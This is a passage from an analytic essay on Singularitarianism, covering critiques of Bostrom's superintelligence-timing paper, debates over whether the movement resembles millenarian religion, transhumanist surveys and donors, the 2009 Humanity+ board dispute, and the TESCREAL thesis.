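A surgeon may perform a risky operation because the patient has agreed to it. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and calls the omission shockingly elitist. He accepts that waiting for every person to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree first. He doubts that they would. He thinks that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would consider the question mad rather than answer 95 percent, 20 percent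 or even 1 percent.

When other readers complained that the paper ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that a patient normally makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, which doesn't depend on who decides. That is a fair defence of analysing the risks, but the comparison still fails because this operation would be performed on eight billion people, including those who refuse it. Haggstrom's majority would also impose the risk on everyone who voted no, although he could reply that this is still far better than letting a few companies decide.

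People would also have good reasons to disagree about when to launch. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, the best launch date is earlier. This is a serious objection to treating delay as the safe choice for everybody. But it assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits, and every model in the paper gives the 1,400 years to everyone. If only one person in a hundred gets them and the rest keep their 40, average life expectancy after success is about 54 years and the tolerable risk falls to about 25 percent. Ninety-nine people in a hundred would then take that risk without gaining any years. Bostrom mentions that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but leaves this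 outside the paper's scope.

In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Several readers thought a machine serving a few powerful people might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. That possibility would lower the tolerable risk further, but nobody can estimate by how much.

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom explains that the risk in his models could also stand for the share of humanity expected to die. A launch certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years therefore scores the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. One reader argued that almost everybody would find the first launch monstrous, yet the second is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, since it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting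 technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances are equal. Those differences are real, but neither makes the second launch attractive.

### A calculation that people may quote as policy

Bostrom's earlier work had helped to persuade many people that the far future matters more than almost anything else, so a paper that left it out came as a shock. Haggstrom accuses him of encouraging people to rush ahead while keeping a convenient defence, that he was only following one moral view to see where it led. Haggstrom thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and postpone the one that includes the far future, and he fears that the heads of AI companies will use the paper to justify what they already want to do.

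Bostrom told other critics that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complicated ethics, and that philosophers can usefully study one part at a time. He also said it would be misleading to call a 97 percent risk acceptable based on the simple model, which shows only that life expectancy rises. When a reader predicted that people would still quote the paper to support going faster, he agreed that this was plausible.

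The paper can be read both ways. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and in the online edition he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers. But in the working paper he calls it "clear" that people now alive can expect to live longer if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. The online edition of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calls this only "plausible". The abstract opens with the surgery comparison and names the person-affecting view in the next sentence, without explaining that this view leaves out every future generation. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared that abstract in February.

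### What survives if the future counts a little?

Most people are probably somewhere between the two extremes. They care more about their parents and children than about strangers in the year 3000, but they would be horrified if humanity ended. To include this in the simple model, suppose that humanity would survive without superintelligence, and that its future beyond the present generation matters as much as the 1,400 years each living person might gain. Then launching now beats never launching only if (1 − x) × 2,800 is more than 1,440, so the tolerable risk falls from 97 percent to about 49 percent. If the future matters ten times as much as those 1,400 years, the tolerable risk is about 9 percent.

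Bostrom would question the first assumption, because he expects other technologies to threaten humanity as well. If superintelligence would protect people from engineered plagues and wars, even someone who cares mainly about the future has a reason to build it eventually, and perhaps to hurry if those dangers are growing faster than AI is getting safer. That reason is based on humanity's survival and doesn't depend on ending ageing.

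The 97 percent figure therefore depends on almost every assumption in the simple model. People have to choose between now and never, care only about those alive today, value the thousandth year as much as the next one, and expect everyone to share the benefits. Removing any one of these assumptions can lower the figure a lot.

The case for a late pause is much more robust. If researchers learn most about a system's safety once they have it to study, both those who count only present people and those who count everyone should want a pause at that point, though the second group would accept a far longer one. They disagree about the years before it. Someone who gives the future substantial weight should use those years to reduce the risk, even if progress is slow. But someone who counts only people now alive has a reason to hurry if a year of safety work would lower the risk by less than roughly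 0.7 percentage points, the reduction needed to offset that year's deaths.

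## Is Singularitarianism a religion?

Some believers in the Singularity expect a mind of almost unlimited power to arrive within their lifetimes, end death and remake the world. Critics have often pointed out that several religions promise something similar. Some of them mean only that the belief resembles a religion. Others conclude that it is a wishful fantasy, but there is much less evidence for that than for the resemblance.

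### "The Rapture for nerds"

The best-known version of the charge is the phrase "the Rapture for nerds," which the science-fiction encyclopedia entry *Singularity* traces to a character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998). The Rapture is the belief, popular among American evangelicals, that Christ will carry the faithful off to heaven in immortal bodies and leave everyone else behind. The phrase was clearly dismissive, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Rapture of the Nerds by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow*. But the nerds in MacLeod's novel do get their Rapture, and they come through it as conscious beings rather than mindless programs.

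The science journalist John Horgan made the charge in earnest in 2008, in an essay on consciousness for a special issue of IEEE Spectrum. According to the issue's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editors had mostly picked contributors who hadn't publicly embraced or rejected "singularity dogma". The title and the word "dogma" suggest that the editors had their own view.

Horgan started from the neural code, the unknown rules by which the brain turns electrical signals into thoughts and memories. He suspected that each person's mind is so individual that nobody could extract it and move it to a machine. He concluded that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision", a product of the yearning for transcendence, as quoted by Messerly (2016), in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*

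The neural code is a real obstacle to uploading and to Kurzweil's plan of building AI by copying the brain's methods, but much less of one to building a machine that works in some other way. Yudkowsky later told Horgan that he didn't expect the first strong AIs to use methods taken from neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes didn't look like birds. Horgan's main remaining argument against the activists is therefore his claim about their motives.

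### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

The most detailed comparison is by a scholar of religion. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, uses that name for popular science books that promise immortality through uploading. He finds the same story in them as in ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation:

- **What is wrong with the world.** In the ancient texts, evil forces make good people suffer. In the modern books, it is the body that holds people back, because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies.
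- **What will put it right.** God will soon defeat evil according to a plan that nobody can change. Moravec and Kurzweil expect evolution, continued by technology, to defeat the limits of the body just as surely.
- **What comes next.** The faithful receive glorified bodies and live forever in a purified kingdom. Uploaded minds live forever as software, at first in robots and later in virtual worlds.
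- **What happens to the dead.** God raises them. Future minds simulate them so accurately that, on the view that a person is a pattern, the copy is as good as the original.

Singularitarianism closely parallels religion, and Kurzweil is open about this. Geraci notes that Kurzweil calls his work a "spiritual quest" and refers to the need for a new religion. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke picture of Kurzweil as a street prophet announcing the end.

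Geraci also claims that Western apocalyptic religion caused these beliefs, which is harder to show. His main evidence is a comparison with Japan, where followers of Shinto see spiritual power in both natural and manufactured objects, and priests performed rituals to introduce early industrial robots to factories. Japanese writers on robots didn't tell the same story of escaping the body. The comparison shows that an interest in robots doesn't have to lead to apocalyptic hopes, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion.

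Geraci relies mainly on two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil. Neither man belonged to the circle that wrote the movement's principles, and the activists disagreed with both about whether a good outcome was inevitable. Geraci's conclusions therefore need a separate test before anyone applies them to the Singularity Institute.

### Hughes and the "messianic" institute

*Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), by James Hughes, the sociologist who called the institute's plan magical thinking, compares modern hopes and fears, including Singularitarianism, with older kinds of *millennialism*, the belief in an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth. Hughes thought each kind encouraged its own mistakes, such as exaggerating a danger, playing it down or deciding that nothing can be done about it. He shared many transhumanist hopes, and he did not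 want readers to dismiss every warning about technology as religious hysteria.

Hughes argued that most Singularitarians see technology much as religious millennialists see prophecy. They think technology will reach its goal despite wars, bans and human incompetence. In contrast, he called the institute's version "messianic", because its members thought a few programmers could decide between catastrophe and paradise. He described the institute as an almost monastic group trying to build a literal god from a machine.

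The label fits the 2001 plan quite well, since it called for a small private team to build one all-powerful machine. It fits less well after 2002, when Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know how to build such a machine safely. Singularitarians then spent years worrying that they might give it the wrong goals, which followers of a messiah don't usually do. But Hughes was right that the institute expected rescue from a superhuman protector.

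### Cohn's five marks

The standard test for such movements comes from the British historian Norman Cohn. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), he studied the prophets and rebels who promised poor people in medieval Europe a new age. He called a religious movement millenarian if the salvation it hoped for was collective, on earth, imminent, total and miraculous. The two main versions of Singularitarianism do differently on this test:

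| Salvation is … | Activists | Kurzweil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Collective:** the faithful enjoy it as a group | Partly. It happens to everyone, including people who never believed in it | Partly. It is open to everyone, but each person has to live long enough |
| **On earth,** not in heaven | Fits | Fits, though people spend much of their time in virtual worlds |
| **Imminent:** it comes soon and suddenly | Fits in 2000, when Yudkowsky wanted to finish by 2010. He later said that nobody could know whether it was near | Soon but not sudden, since progress follows a smooth curve |
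| **Total:** life becomes perfect, not just better | Total, but perfection is only a hope and everyone may die | Fits better, though some dangers remain |
| **Miraculous:** supernatural powers bring it about | Fails | Fails |

Neither version is millenarian by Cohn's definition, because nobody in either expects supernatural help. But Cohn saw the same pattern in movements that didn't believe in miracles. The entry *Norman Cohn* in the Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements says he found medieval fantasies under the scientific language of Nazi racism and Soviet communism.

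Later scholars have widened the definition to include secular movements. The religion scholar Catherine Wessinger distinguishes several types, set out in CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021). *Progressive* millennialists believe people can bring about the new age by steadily improving society. *Avertive* millennialists expect a great catastrophe but believe people can prevent it by responding in the right way. Kurzweil belongs mostly to the progressive type, and the activists have moved steadily towards the avertive one.

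Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, uses a similarly wide definition and identifies two central predictions, the Singularity and human immortality. This fits the movement's history well, since many people have believed in both. But a definition that doesn't require a miracle also covers beliefs that people wouldn't normally call religious. For example, someone who thinks that a nuclear war could end civilisation, and that a treaty could prevent it, comes close to being an avertive millennialist, but we learn nothing about nuclear weapons by calling them that.

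### How good are the replies?

Singularitarians had answers to the charge that their movement is a religion before most scholars made it. Under the founding text's principle of Ultratechnology, the Singularity is a natural event that people bring about with technology. Yudkowsky added that anyone who mainly wanted to bring about Armageddon should call themselves an "Armageddonist". He was strict about this because he expected "a lot of loonies" to turn up if the movement went public.

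The rule answers the charge in Cohn's original sense, since people who expect to reach their goal by engineering aren't waiting for a miracle. It doesn't answer Geraci or Hughes, who already accept that the means are technological. They argue that the machine takes over the role God used to have, because it judges what is good, ends death and has more power than any human institution could resist. The activists can reply that a sufficiently intelligent machine really might have such power, but this defends their forecast without disputing that the machine resembles God.

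A better answer is that the outcome is uncertain. Yudkowsky refused to promise paradise and thought humanity might lose everything. In the apocalyptic texts that Geraci describes, individuals may be lost but God can't fail. The activists' version has no such guarantee, and this is its largest difference from those texts. Kurzweil can't give this answer as easily because, although he admits there are dangers, he treats the growth of technology as a law.

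Singularitarians also say that there is no elect, a chosen group saved while others are lost. Hughes disagreed, because he thought most of them expected to be among the lucky people who would merge with superintelligence. His clearest example is Moravec, who wrote that a being that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten". Moravec's account does describe an elect, but the activists' principle of Globalism rules this kind out by requiring followers to share whatever happens to the majority. However, the principle only covers who benefits from the Singularity, so those who bring it about could still be an elect, a few programmers who understand the danger and save everyone else.

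When people call his belief a faith, Kurzweil says that he started from measurements of computing, not from a wish to find a new religion. This is a real difference, because a projection from data can turn out to be wrong, but it counts for less if the person who made the projection never accepts that it was. Kurzweil missed several of his dates, then said he was on track after lowering his estimate of the computing power that a human mind requires. According to CenSAMM, the biblical scholar Dale Allison lists the reinterpretation of disappointed hopes among the recurring features of millenarian movements. Scientists also revise their estimates, so the more important question is whether Kurzweil would accept any result as evidence against his overall theory, which he has not made clear.

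New Savanna (2026), a blog, points out another difference. William Miller's followers, who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, could only wait, whereas the people who now predict that AI will transform or destroy the world are often building it. This is not entirely new, since revolutionaries inspired by millenarian ideas have overthrown governments, and Cohn's modern examples ran states. Still, the AI forecast could come true partly because people believed it, which was never possible for Miller's.

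### Does the fear of death drive the belief?

Horgan and Geraci attribute the belief to a longing to escape human limits, above all death. Plenty of material supports this. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. Kurzweil has said he hopes to recreate his father, who died in 1970. Yudkowsky gave his grandparents' survival as a reason to hurry. The magazine that published Horgan's essay also complained, when it announced the special issue, that the debate had "too much fixation on death avoidance".

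This shows that believers care about death, as immortalists say openly, but not that they believe in the Singularity because they fear dying. Some evidence also points the other way. In 2000 Yudkowsky thought people might reasonably accept a Singularity that killed them all, and many of his later followers think a superintelligence will probably kill everyone. People looking for comfort could find a more reassuring belief. A critic might answer that these followers have turned their fear into a prophecy of doom. But if fear of death explains both the hope of living forever and the expectation of dying soon, it seems able to explain almost any belief.

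The fear of death has also led people to different conclusions. De Grey's plan doesn't need a superintelligence, and the members of People Unlimited believe that they are already immortal and so don't need technology. The fear can therefore explain why someone looks for a way to avoid death, but not why they choose the Singularity.

When Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he had a chance at immortality, Yudkowsky said that literal immortality would probably conflict with the laws of physics. He wants to live one more day, expects to want the same tomorrow, and concludes that he wants a very long life. He said he couldn't imagine himself a trillion years from now. People aren't always the best judges of their own motives, but his account sounds more like an ordinary attachment to life than a longing for heaven.

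The anthropologist Abou Farman spent time in immortalist communities in the United States, including people who had signed up for cryonics, and wrote about them in *On Not Dying* (2020). He argues that immortalism grew out of secular thought and isn't a religion in disguise. Secular thought had rejected the soul and the afterlife, but people still had to face their own deaths. If nothing of a person survives, death is a complete loss, and science is the only place left to look for help. On this account, immortalists take the secular view of death more seriously than most people do. Farman's fieldwork is good evidence of how the people he studied understand their own hopes, but it can't show how common those hopes are outside those groups.

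Jeffrey (2025), in *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, a doctoral dissertation at York University in Toronto, used long interviews with transhumanists and with engineers, scientists and innovators. She analysed the interviews with grounded theory, a method that builds categories from the data instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. She set out to learn how ideas about the future affect decisions and funding in the present, rather than why people believe. She argues that transhumanism is flexible enough for very different people to work together, and that this flexibility also makes it prone to splitting. That is a reason to doubt that one hidden motive explains everybody in the movement.

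To test the claim properly, researchers would have to compare believers with similar people who don't believe, and find out whether the fear came before the belief. Neither Farman nor Jeffrey designed their work to do this. Cohn's change of mind is another reason for caution. He had explained mass movements partly through unconscious fantasies, but by the time he retired he had decided that psychoanalysis couldn't explain social phenomena.

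### Mormon transhumanists

Some transhumanists are openly religious, and the best organised of them belong to the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Mormons believe that human beings can become gods, so the idea of radical improvement is less strange to them than to most Christians. In a 2006 document, the association compared the Singularity with the Millennium of Mormon prophecy, saying that both are nearer than most people think, change minds and bodies, and may bring immortality. It also suggested that people might resurrect one another, in which case science could provide the means.

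Cohn's last mark is harder to apply here, because these Mormons can see the same event as both a feat of engineering and the fulfilment of God's plan. Under Yudkowsky's rule they could be Singularitarians, provided they didn't rely on prophecy in the engineering.

Lincoln Cannon, one of the association's founders, nevertheless refuses the name. Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, gives these reasons:

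- People associate the word with the view that the Singularity is simply good, but he thinks it could bring wonder or horror.
- They associate it with inevitability, and he thinks people should act as if their choices matter, since nobody knows that they don't.
- They associate it with indifference to whether humans have a place in the future, which he considers immoral.
- The word is cumbersome.

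Cannon's first two objections apply much more to Kurzweil than to the activists, who, like Cannon, thought the outcome was open and wanted people to influence it. The third applies to some of what Yudkowsky wrote in 2000, but not to his later work. Cannon wants people to guide a dangerous transition towards a compassionate superintelligence, which would make him a Singularitarian in roughly the activist sense. He rejects the word because by 2016 most people no longer used it that way.

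Cannon, a religious transhumanist, objects to Singularitarianism partly because he finds too much blind faith in it. He did not dispute Hughes's comparison, and in *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (2008) he called Hughes's article excellent, but Hughes found that most Singularitarians angrily rejected such comparisons.

### Why the likeness doesn't settle the forecast

Horgan, who had called the Singularity an escapist fantasy, asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky answered. He argued that whether a self-improving AI speeds up or stalls depends on facts about computer science, and that some people would be escapist in either case. He compared the question to a claim that there are goblins in the closet, which can be checked by looking.

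Horgan is right that the enthusiasm of people who want something to be true is poor evidence for it. Suppose you give the Singularity a 20 percent chance, and then meet a group of people who long for transcendence and believe in it. Such people might believe with 90 percent probability if it were coming and 80 percent if it weren't, in which case their belief should raise your estimate only to about 22 percent. But it would be just as wrong to lower the estimate because they want it to be true. The estimate should depend on the evidence about Good's premises, such as whether progress in AI research speeds up further progress.

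Messerly makes the same point, that people can want things that turn out to be true. He goes further and argues that technological immortality has an advantage over the religious kind because it is based on science. That gives it too much credit, because although nothing known to science rules out uploading, nobody has done it, and something possible in principle may never happen.

Critics can also point to the long record of failed prophecies. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council compares today's fears about AI with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for an apocalypse. The list is good evidence that people can be very sure of the end of the world for bad reasons, but weaker evidence about the risk itself. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody can ever look back on human extinction. Anyone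 alive to check will therefore find that every past prediction of extinction failed, however dangerous the world has been. Predictions of paradise don't have this problem, because people would have been there to notice if one had come true. Failed predictions of paradise are therefore clearer evidence against Kurzweil's optimism than failed predictions of doom are against Yudkowsky's fears.

Hughes made better use of the comparison, as a guide to the mistakes believers are likely to make. Someone who thinks progress is inevitable tends to play down the dangers, as Kurzweil did when he proposed to control a hostile AI with a more intelligent one. Someone who thinks a small group can save the world tends to exaggerate both the danger and the group's importance, as Yudkowsky did when he expected nanotechnology to destroy civilisation unless his project came first. Critics found both mistakes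 by examining the arguments, but anyone who had noticed the likeness to older movements would have known to look for them early.

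## Who joined, who paid and what were the movement's politics?

Claims about what Singularitarians want or fear are hard to test because nobody has ever counted them. Yudkowsky approved the members of the first mailing list himself, but anyone could call themselves a Singularitarian. The nearest thing to a census is a set of surveys by the World Transhumanist Association. Nick Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the association in the late 1990s as a more academic and politically mixed group than the Extropians. James Hughes, who ran the surveys, was also its secretary and, for about two years, its executive director.

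### What the surveys counted

The association had about 5,000 members in 2007. More than 1,100 people answered two of its earlier surveys, according to Hughes (2007), and about 45 percent of the members lived in the United States. Reynolds (2008), in *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, reported that 90 percent of those who answered the 2007 survey were men.

Hughes (2006), in *Politics of the WTA*, posted the political results for 2003 and 2005 to an Extropian mailing list, in reply to people who had called the association socialist. Added up by group, they come to this:

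| Political group | 2003 | 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left, from US-style liberals to communists | 35% | 38% |
| Libertarians, including European liberals | 23% | 22% |
| Conservatives | 4% | 2% |
| Moderates | 7% | 8% |
| Upwingers and others | 17% | 17% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Hughes later wrote that across the surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007, the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one. In these figures the ratio is 1.3 to 1 in 2003 and 1.6 to 1 in 2005. It depends a good deal on whether European liberals, who made up 6 or 7 percent of respondents, are counted as libertarians. Leaving them out raises the ratios to 1.7 and 2.2. In 2006 Hughes was trying to show that the association wasn't socialist, so he had a reason to include them. Either way, the left was the largest group but well short of a majority.

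The surveys are much less informative about the Singularity. In 2007 almost a third of respondents agreed that emerging technologies would cause "an abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". Reynolds concluded that a large minority was happily promoting technologies it expected to do harm, though some respondents may have taken "cataclysmic" to mean only a great upheaval. The question is also a poor test of belief in the Singularity. Kurzweil would have had to disagree with the statement because he expects the Singularity in 2045, at the end of a smooth curve, while someone who expected a nanotechnological war and no superintelligence could have agreed.

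In 2005 Hughes and Bostrom founded a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which became the home of left-wing transhumanists. The IEET surveyed its audience in 2013, and just over 400 people answered. Hughes (2013) reported in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism* that almost half supported both transhumanism and singularitarianism. A quarter supported only transhumanism, and about a third supported neither.

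Only 52 percent of supporters of singularitarianism expected an abrupt, cataclysmic change by 2050, compared with 31 percent of everyone else. If 48 of every 100 respondents were supporters, about 25 supporters and 16 others expected this. Anyone who used this expectation to identify Singularitarians would therefore miss almost half of them, and about two in five of the people they identified would not be supporters. Hughes admitted that he couldn't tell what supporters meant by the Singularity or whether they thought it would be good.

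Many respondents to the same survey shared the immortalists' hopes. About half called themselves "technoprogressive", the IEET's word for left-leaning people who welcome new technology. Of these, 88 percent thought it would be good if people could live in good health for hundreds of years or longer, and 68 percent would consider being frozen if they had no other way to go on living. Among the other respondents, the figures were 62 and 41 percent. Fewer technoprogressives supported singularitarianism (63 percent) than much longer lives.

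The survey respondents had joined or followed a transhumanist organisation and chose to answer, so they don't represent AI researchers who accepted Good's argument but never joined anything. The surveys also had no question about what respondents had done about the Singularity, so they don't show how many were Singularitarians in the activist sense.

### Donors to both causes

The Singularity Institute started with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its best-known later donor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, who began to support it on a larger scale in 2006 by matching up to $100,000 of other people's gifts. In September of that year he pledged $3.5 million, about 35 times as much, to the Methuselah Foundation, a charity that Aubrey de Grey had co-founded to support research on ageing. Most of that pledge was also in matching funds. According to the Institute's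 own donor list, Thiel's foundation gave it about $1.6 million over the years.

In 2012 Hughes called Thiel the principal backer of both organisations. In IEET (2016), an open letter to the think tank's supporters, he wrote that Thiel's philanthropy "has dominated futurist organizations". Hughes saw this as a rival, since the IEET had only a few tens of thousands of dollars a year. But Thiel did matter a great deal, because in a field that poor, a donor who gave a few hundred thousand dollars could decide which groups had offices and staff.

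Thiel's share shrank as other people gave more. De Grey put about $13 million of his inheritance into research on ageing. In 2020 Open Philanthropy granted about $7.7 million to the Singularity Institute, by then renamed MIRI. Open Philanthropy is a large foundation close to effective altruism, the movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of Ethereum, gave it about $4.4 million. Like Thiel, Buterin was a large donor to both causes, as he had also given $2.4 million to de Grey's foundation in 2018.

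A common donor is good evidence that two groups moved in the same circles, but weaker evidence that they agreed. Thiel was also the main funder of a political committee that backed the libertarian Ron Paul for president in 2012, but that is not evidence that de Grey shares Paul's views on central banking.

### The Singularity Summits

The institute spent part of the 2006 money on a free public conference at Stanford University, the first Singularity Summit. Kurzweil was the main attraction, and Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Max More also spoke. The organisers invited opponents too. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted Kurzweil's forecasts, and the environmentalist Bill McKibben thought people should not want to become more than human.

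The summit took place every year from 2006 to 2012 and usually drew several hundred people. It started at Stanford, moved to San Francisco and then San Jose, and from 2009 alternated between New York and San Francisco.

Life extension was a regular topic at the summits. At the 2009 summit in New York, where Chalmers presented the argument he published a year later, de Grey compared the Singularity with what he called the "Methuselarity", the moment when medicine reaches longevity escape velocity. He pointed out that an intelligence explosion needs progress to keep speeding up, whereas after the Methuselarity people can stay ahead of ageing with slower and slower progress.

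The summits also introduced entrepreneurs to investors. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, spoke at the 2010 summit and used the occasion to meet Thiel, whose fund became one of their first large investors. That meeting probably did more to bring powerful AI closer than anything the institute itself programmed. In 2012 the institute sold the summit to Singularity University.

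### What the left objected to

Hughes had been arguing with libertarian transhumanists since the association's early years. In his essay *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, he blamed much of the movement's politics on "elitist, male, American libertarianism". He thought people who cared only about individual liberty had no answer to fears that new technology would be unsafe or reserved for the rich, and that they had little interest in solidarity between enhanced people and everyone else.

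His more specific complaint was that Singularitarians, who expect a superintelligence to solve every problem soon, see no need to redistribute wealth or cut carbon emissions now. He thought this explained why the idea appealed to libertarians such as Thiel and Diamandis. In the Singularitarian view, governments would be too slow to affect the outcome, and a few programmers could do all that was necessary.

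Hughes accepted that AI and related technologies might advance quickly, but he expected their effects to build up gradually, giving democratic governments time to act. He also saw drawbacks in his own approach. Controlling dangerous AI might require international police actions like those against weapons of mass destruction, and he noted that such efforts had led to the invasion of Iraq. Off-switches for the internet might stop a dangerous program, but they would also help governments silence people.

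Hughes's survey doesn't fit his explanation very well. Among the radical leftists who answered in 2013, 58 percent supported singularitarianism, compared with 45 percent of other respondents. He suggested that revolutionaries have always liked the idea of a sudden break that leads to a new society. A 13-point gap among about 400 self-selected readers is weak evidence, but it counts against the view that singularitarianism is naturally a belief of the libertarian right.

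Some critics on the left thought Hughes described his own movement too favorably. The Amor Mundi blog post *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009) objected to his presenting a guaranteed basic income as a transhumanist cause. It said that only a tiny minority of transhumanists supported one, and that a larger number would attack it as "evil socialism". The 2003 and 2005 surveys don't show a libertarian majority, but they counted all members equally, and the richest or most vocal members may have had different politics from the rest.

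### Was there a takeover in 2009?

In 2012 Hughes accused libertarians and Singularitarians of campaigning in 2009 to take over the board of the World Transhumanist Association, which had begun to call itself Humanity+, and of pushing out the left. He named Patri Friedman as one of their allies. Friedman, a grandson of the economist Milton Friedman, was a leader of the seasteading movement, which wants to build independent cities at sea and which Thiel also funded. Hughes claimed that the two groups had dominated organised transhumanism since then with the help of Thiel's money.

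Anyone who had paid dues by 10 January could stand or vote in the election that began two days later, according to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *January 2009 Humanity+ (WTA) Board Elections* (2008). A group campaigning for seats could therefore have signed up its friends in the week of the deadline.

The results look less like a purge. According to the Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Congratulations to the New Humanity+ Board* (2009), the members elected Sonia Arrison, George Dvorsky, Ben Goertzel, Todd Huffman and Mike LaTorra to two-year seats. Friedman, Jonas Lamis and Mike Treder got only one-year terms. A year later the IEET described four of the eight as its own: Dvorsky, Goertzel, LaTorra and Treder. Goertzel had also been the Singularity Institute's director of research, so he could count for either side.

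Hughes himself stayed on. In August 2009 he sent the press release announcing Alex Lightman as the association's new executive director, which Clement (2009) forwarded with congratulations in *Alex Lightman Appointed Executive Director of Humanity+*. He left the board the following January, along with Bostrom, Dvorsky and Treder. According to the notice in IEET (2010), the four were "stepping down" after eight years of service, and Goertzel would chair the new board. Dvorsky had a year of his term left. One commenter on the notice called the departures a formal "divorce" and hoped that Humanity+ would return to "radical and visionary futurism".

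Lincoln Cannon, who belonged to neither camp, also remembered the departures as voluntary, writing in *MTA Affiliation and Unaffiliation with Humanity+* (2010) that Bostrom and Hughes "chose not to continue". Hughes had begun to withdraw much earlier. He gave up the post of executive director in 2006, mainly to spend more time on the IEET, according to *Leadership changes at the WTA* (2006). These accounts do not rule out a quarrel, and the two men may have resigned because they expected to be outvoted.

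In April 2010 the new Humanity+ board ended the organisation's affiliation programme, cutting formal ties with seven groups. The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *Humanity+ Affiliation Program Terminated* (2010) lists not only the IEET but also the Singularity Institute and the Immortality Institute among them, which is hard to reconcile with a Singularitarian takeover. Cannon suspected that the directors wanted to be rid of the Mormons and dropped every group to avoid looking anti-religious.

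Some members had their own reasons for wanting a change. During the vote, Fight Aging!'s *Humanity+ Board Elections Underway* (2009) complained that the association now gave too much attention to policy, government and environmentalists, and too little to progress. The blog's author, who campaigned for longer lives, preferred "freedom, and getting things done directly". In a later post, *Humanity+ Board Elections Open*, he was happier with the changed board, which he found "perhaps more energetic". The association had moved away from Hughes's politics, and some immortalists welcomed this. The evidence for a coordinated plan, or for Thiel's part in one, comes almost entirely from Hughes.

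### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres put Singularitarianism into a much larger story. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means a modern hope of spreading through space and merging with machines. Rationalism is the community that Yudkowsky built around clear thinking, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. Gebru and Torres published the full argument in the journal First Monday in April 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

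1. The seven movements share founders, members and donors, and several grew out of earlier ones on the list.
2. They descend from the eugenics of the twentieth century, mainly through transhumanism.
3. They promise that artificial general intelligence will bring utopia and warn that it may bring extinction. Both beliefs give rich people a reason to pay for it.
4. Companies therefore build systems with no defined purpose, which engineers can't properly test, and neglect the harm that AI already does to poor people, minorities and the environment.

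Singularitarianism matters most to the third step, because it supplies the idea that one invention will decide everything. Gebru and Torres apply this to both optimists who want to go faster and "doomers" who expect a disaster. They argue that many doomers still conclude that the right people should build the machine first. That conclusion fairly describes the Singularity Institute's plan in its early years.

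Their evidence on eugenics starts with the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. They also regard the wish to engineer better humans as a new form of eugenics. Critics of the movement also cite a 1996 message to the Extropians' list in which Bostrom used a racial slur and claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and said the message didn't represent his views.

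Huxley's part in the history and the message are both real, but they explain little about Singularitarianism, whose central idea came from Good and Vinge and concerns the design of machines. Yudkowsky's founding principles don't mention breeding or selection, and the principle of Globalism was meant to keep out people who wanted the benefits for a chosen few.

Whether transhumanists in general support eugenics depends on what the word includes. In the 2013 survey, 61 percent of the technoprogressives thought that parents should be able to choose their children's sex, intelligence and other characteristics. If that is eugenics, many of them support it. But eugenics in the last century is notorious because governments sterilised people by force, and Hughes reports that almost all transhumanists today insist on reproductive freedom. Gebru and Torres can reply that free choices by prejudiced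 or unequal people might still produce an ugly result. That is a good argument about genetic policy, whether or not transhumanism descends from eugenics.

### Shared people and different beliefs

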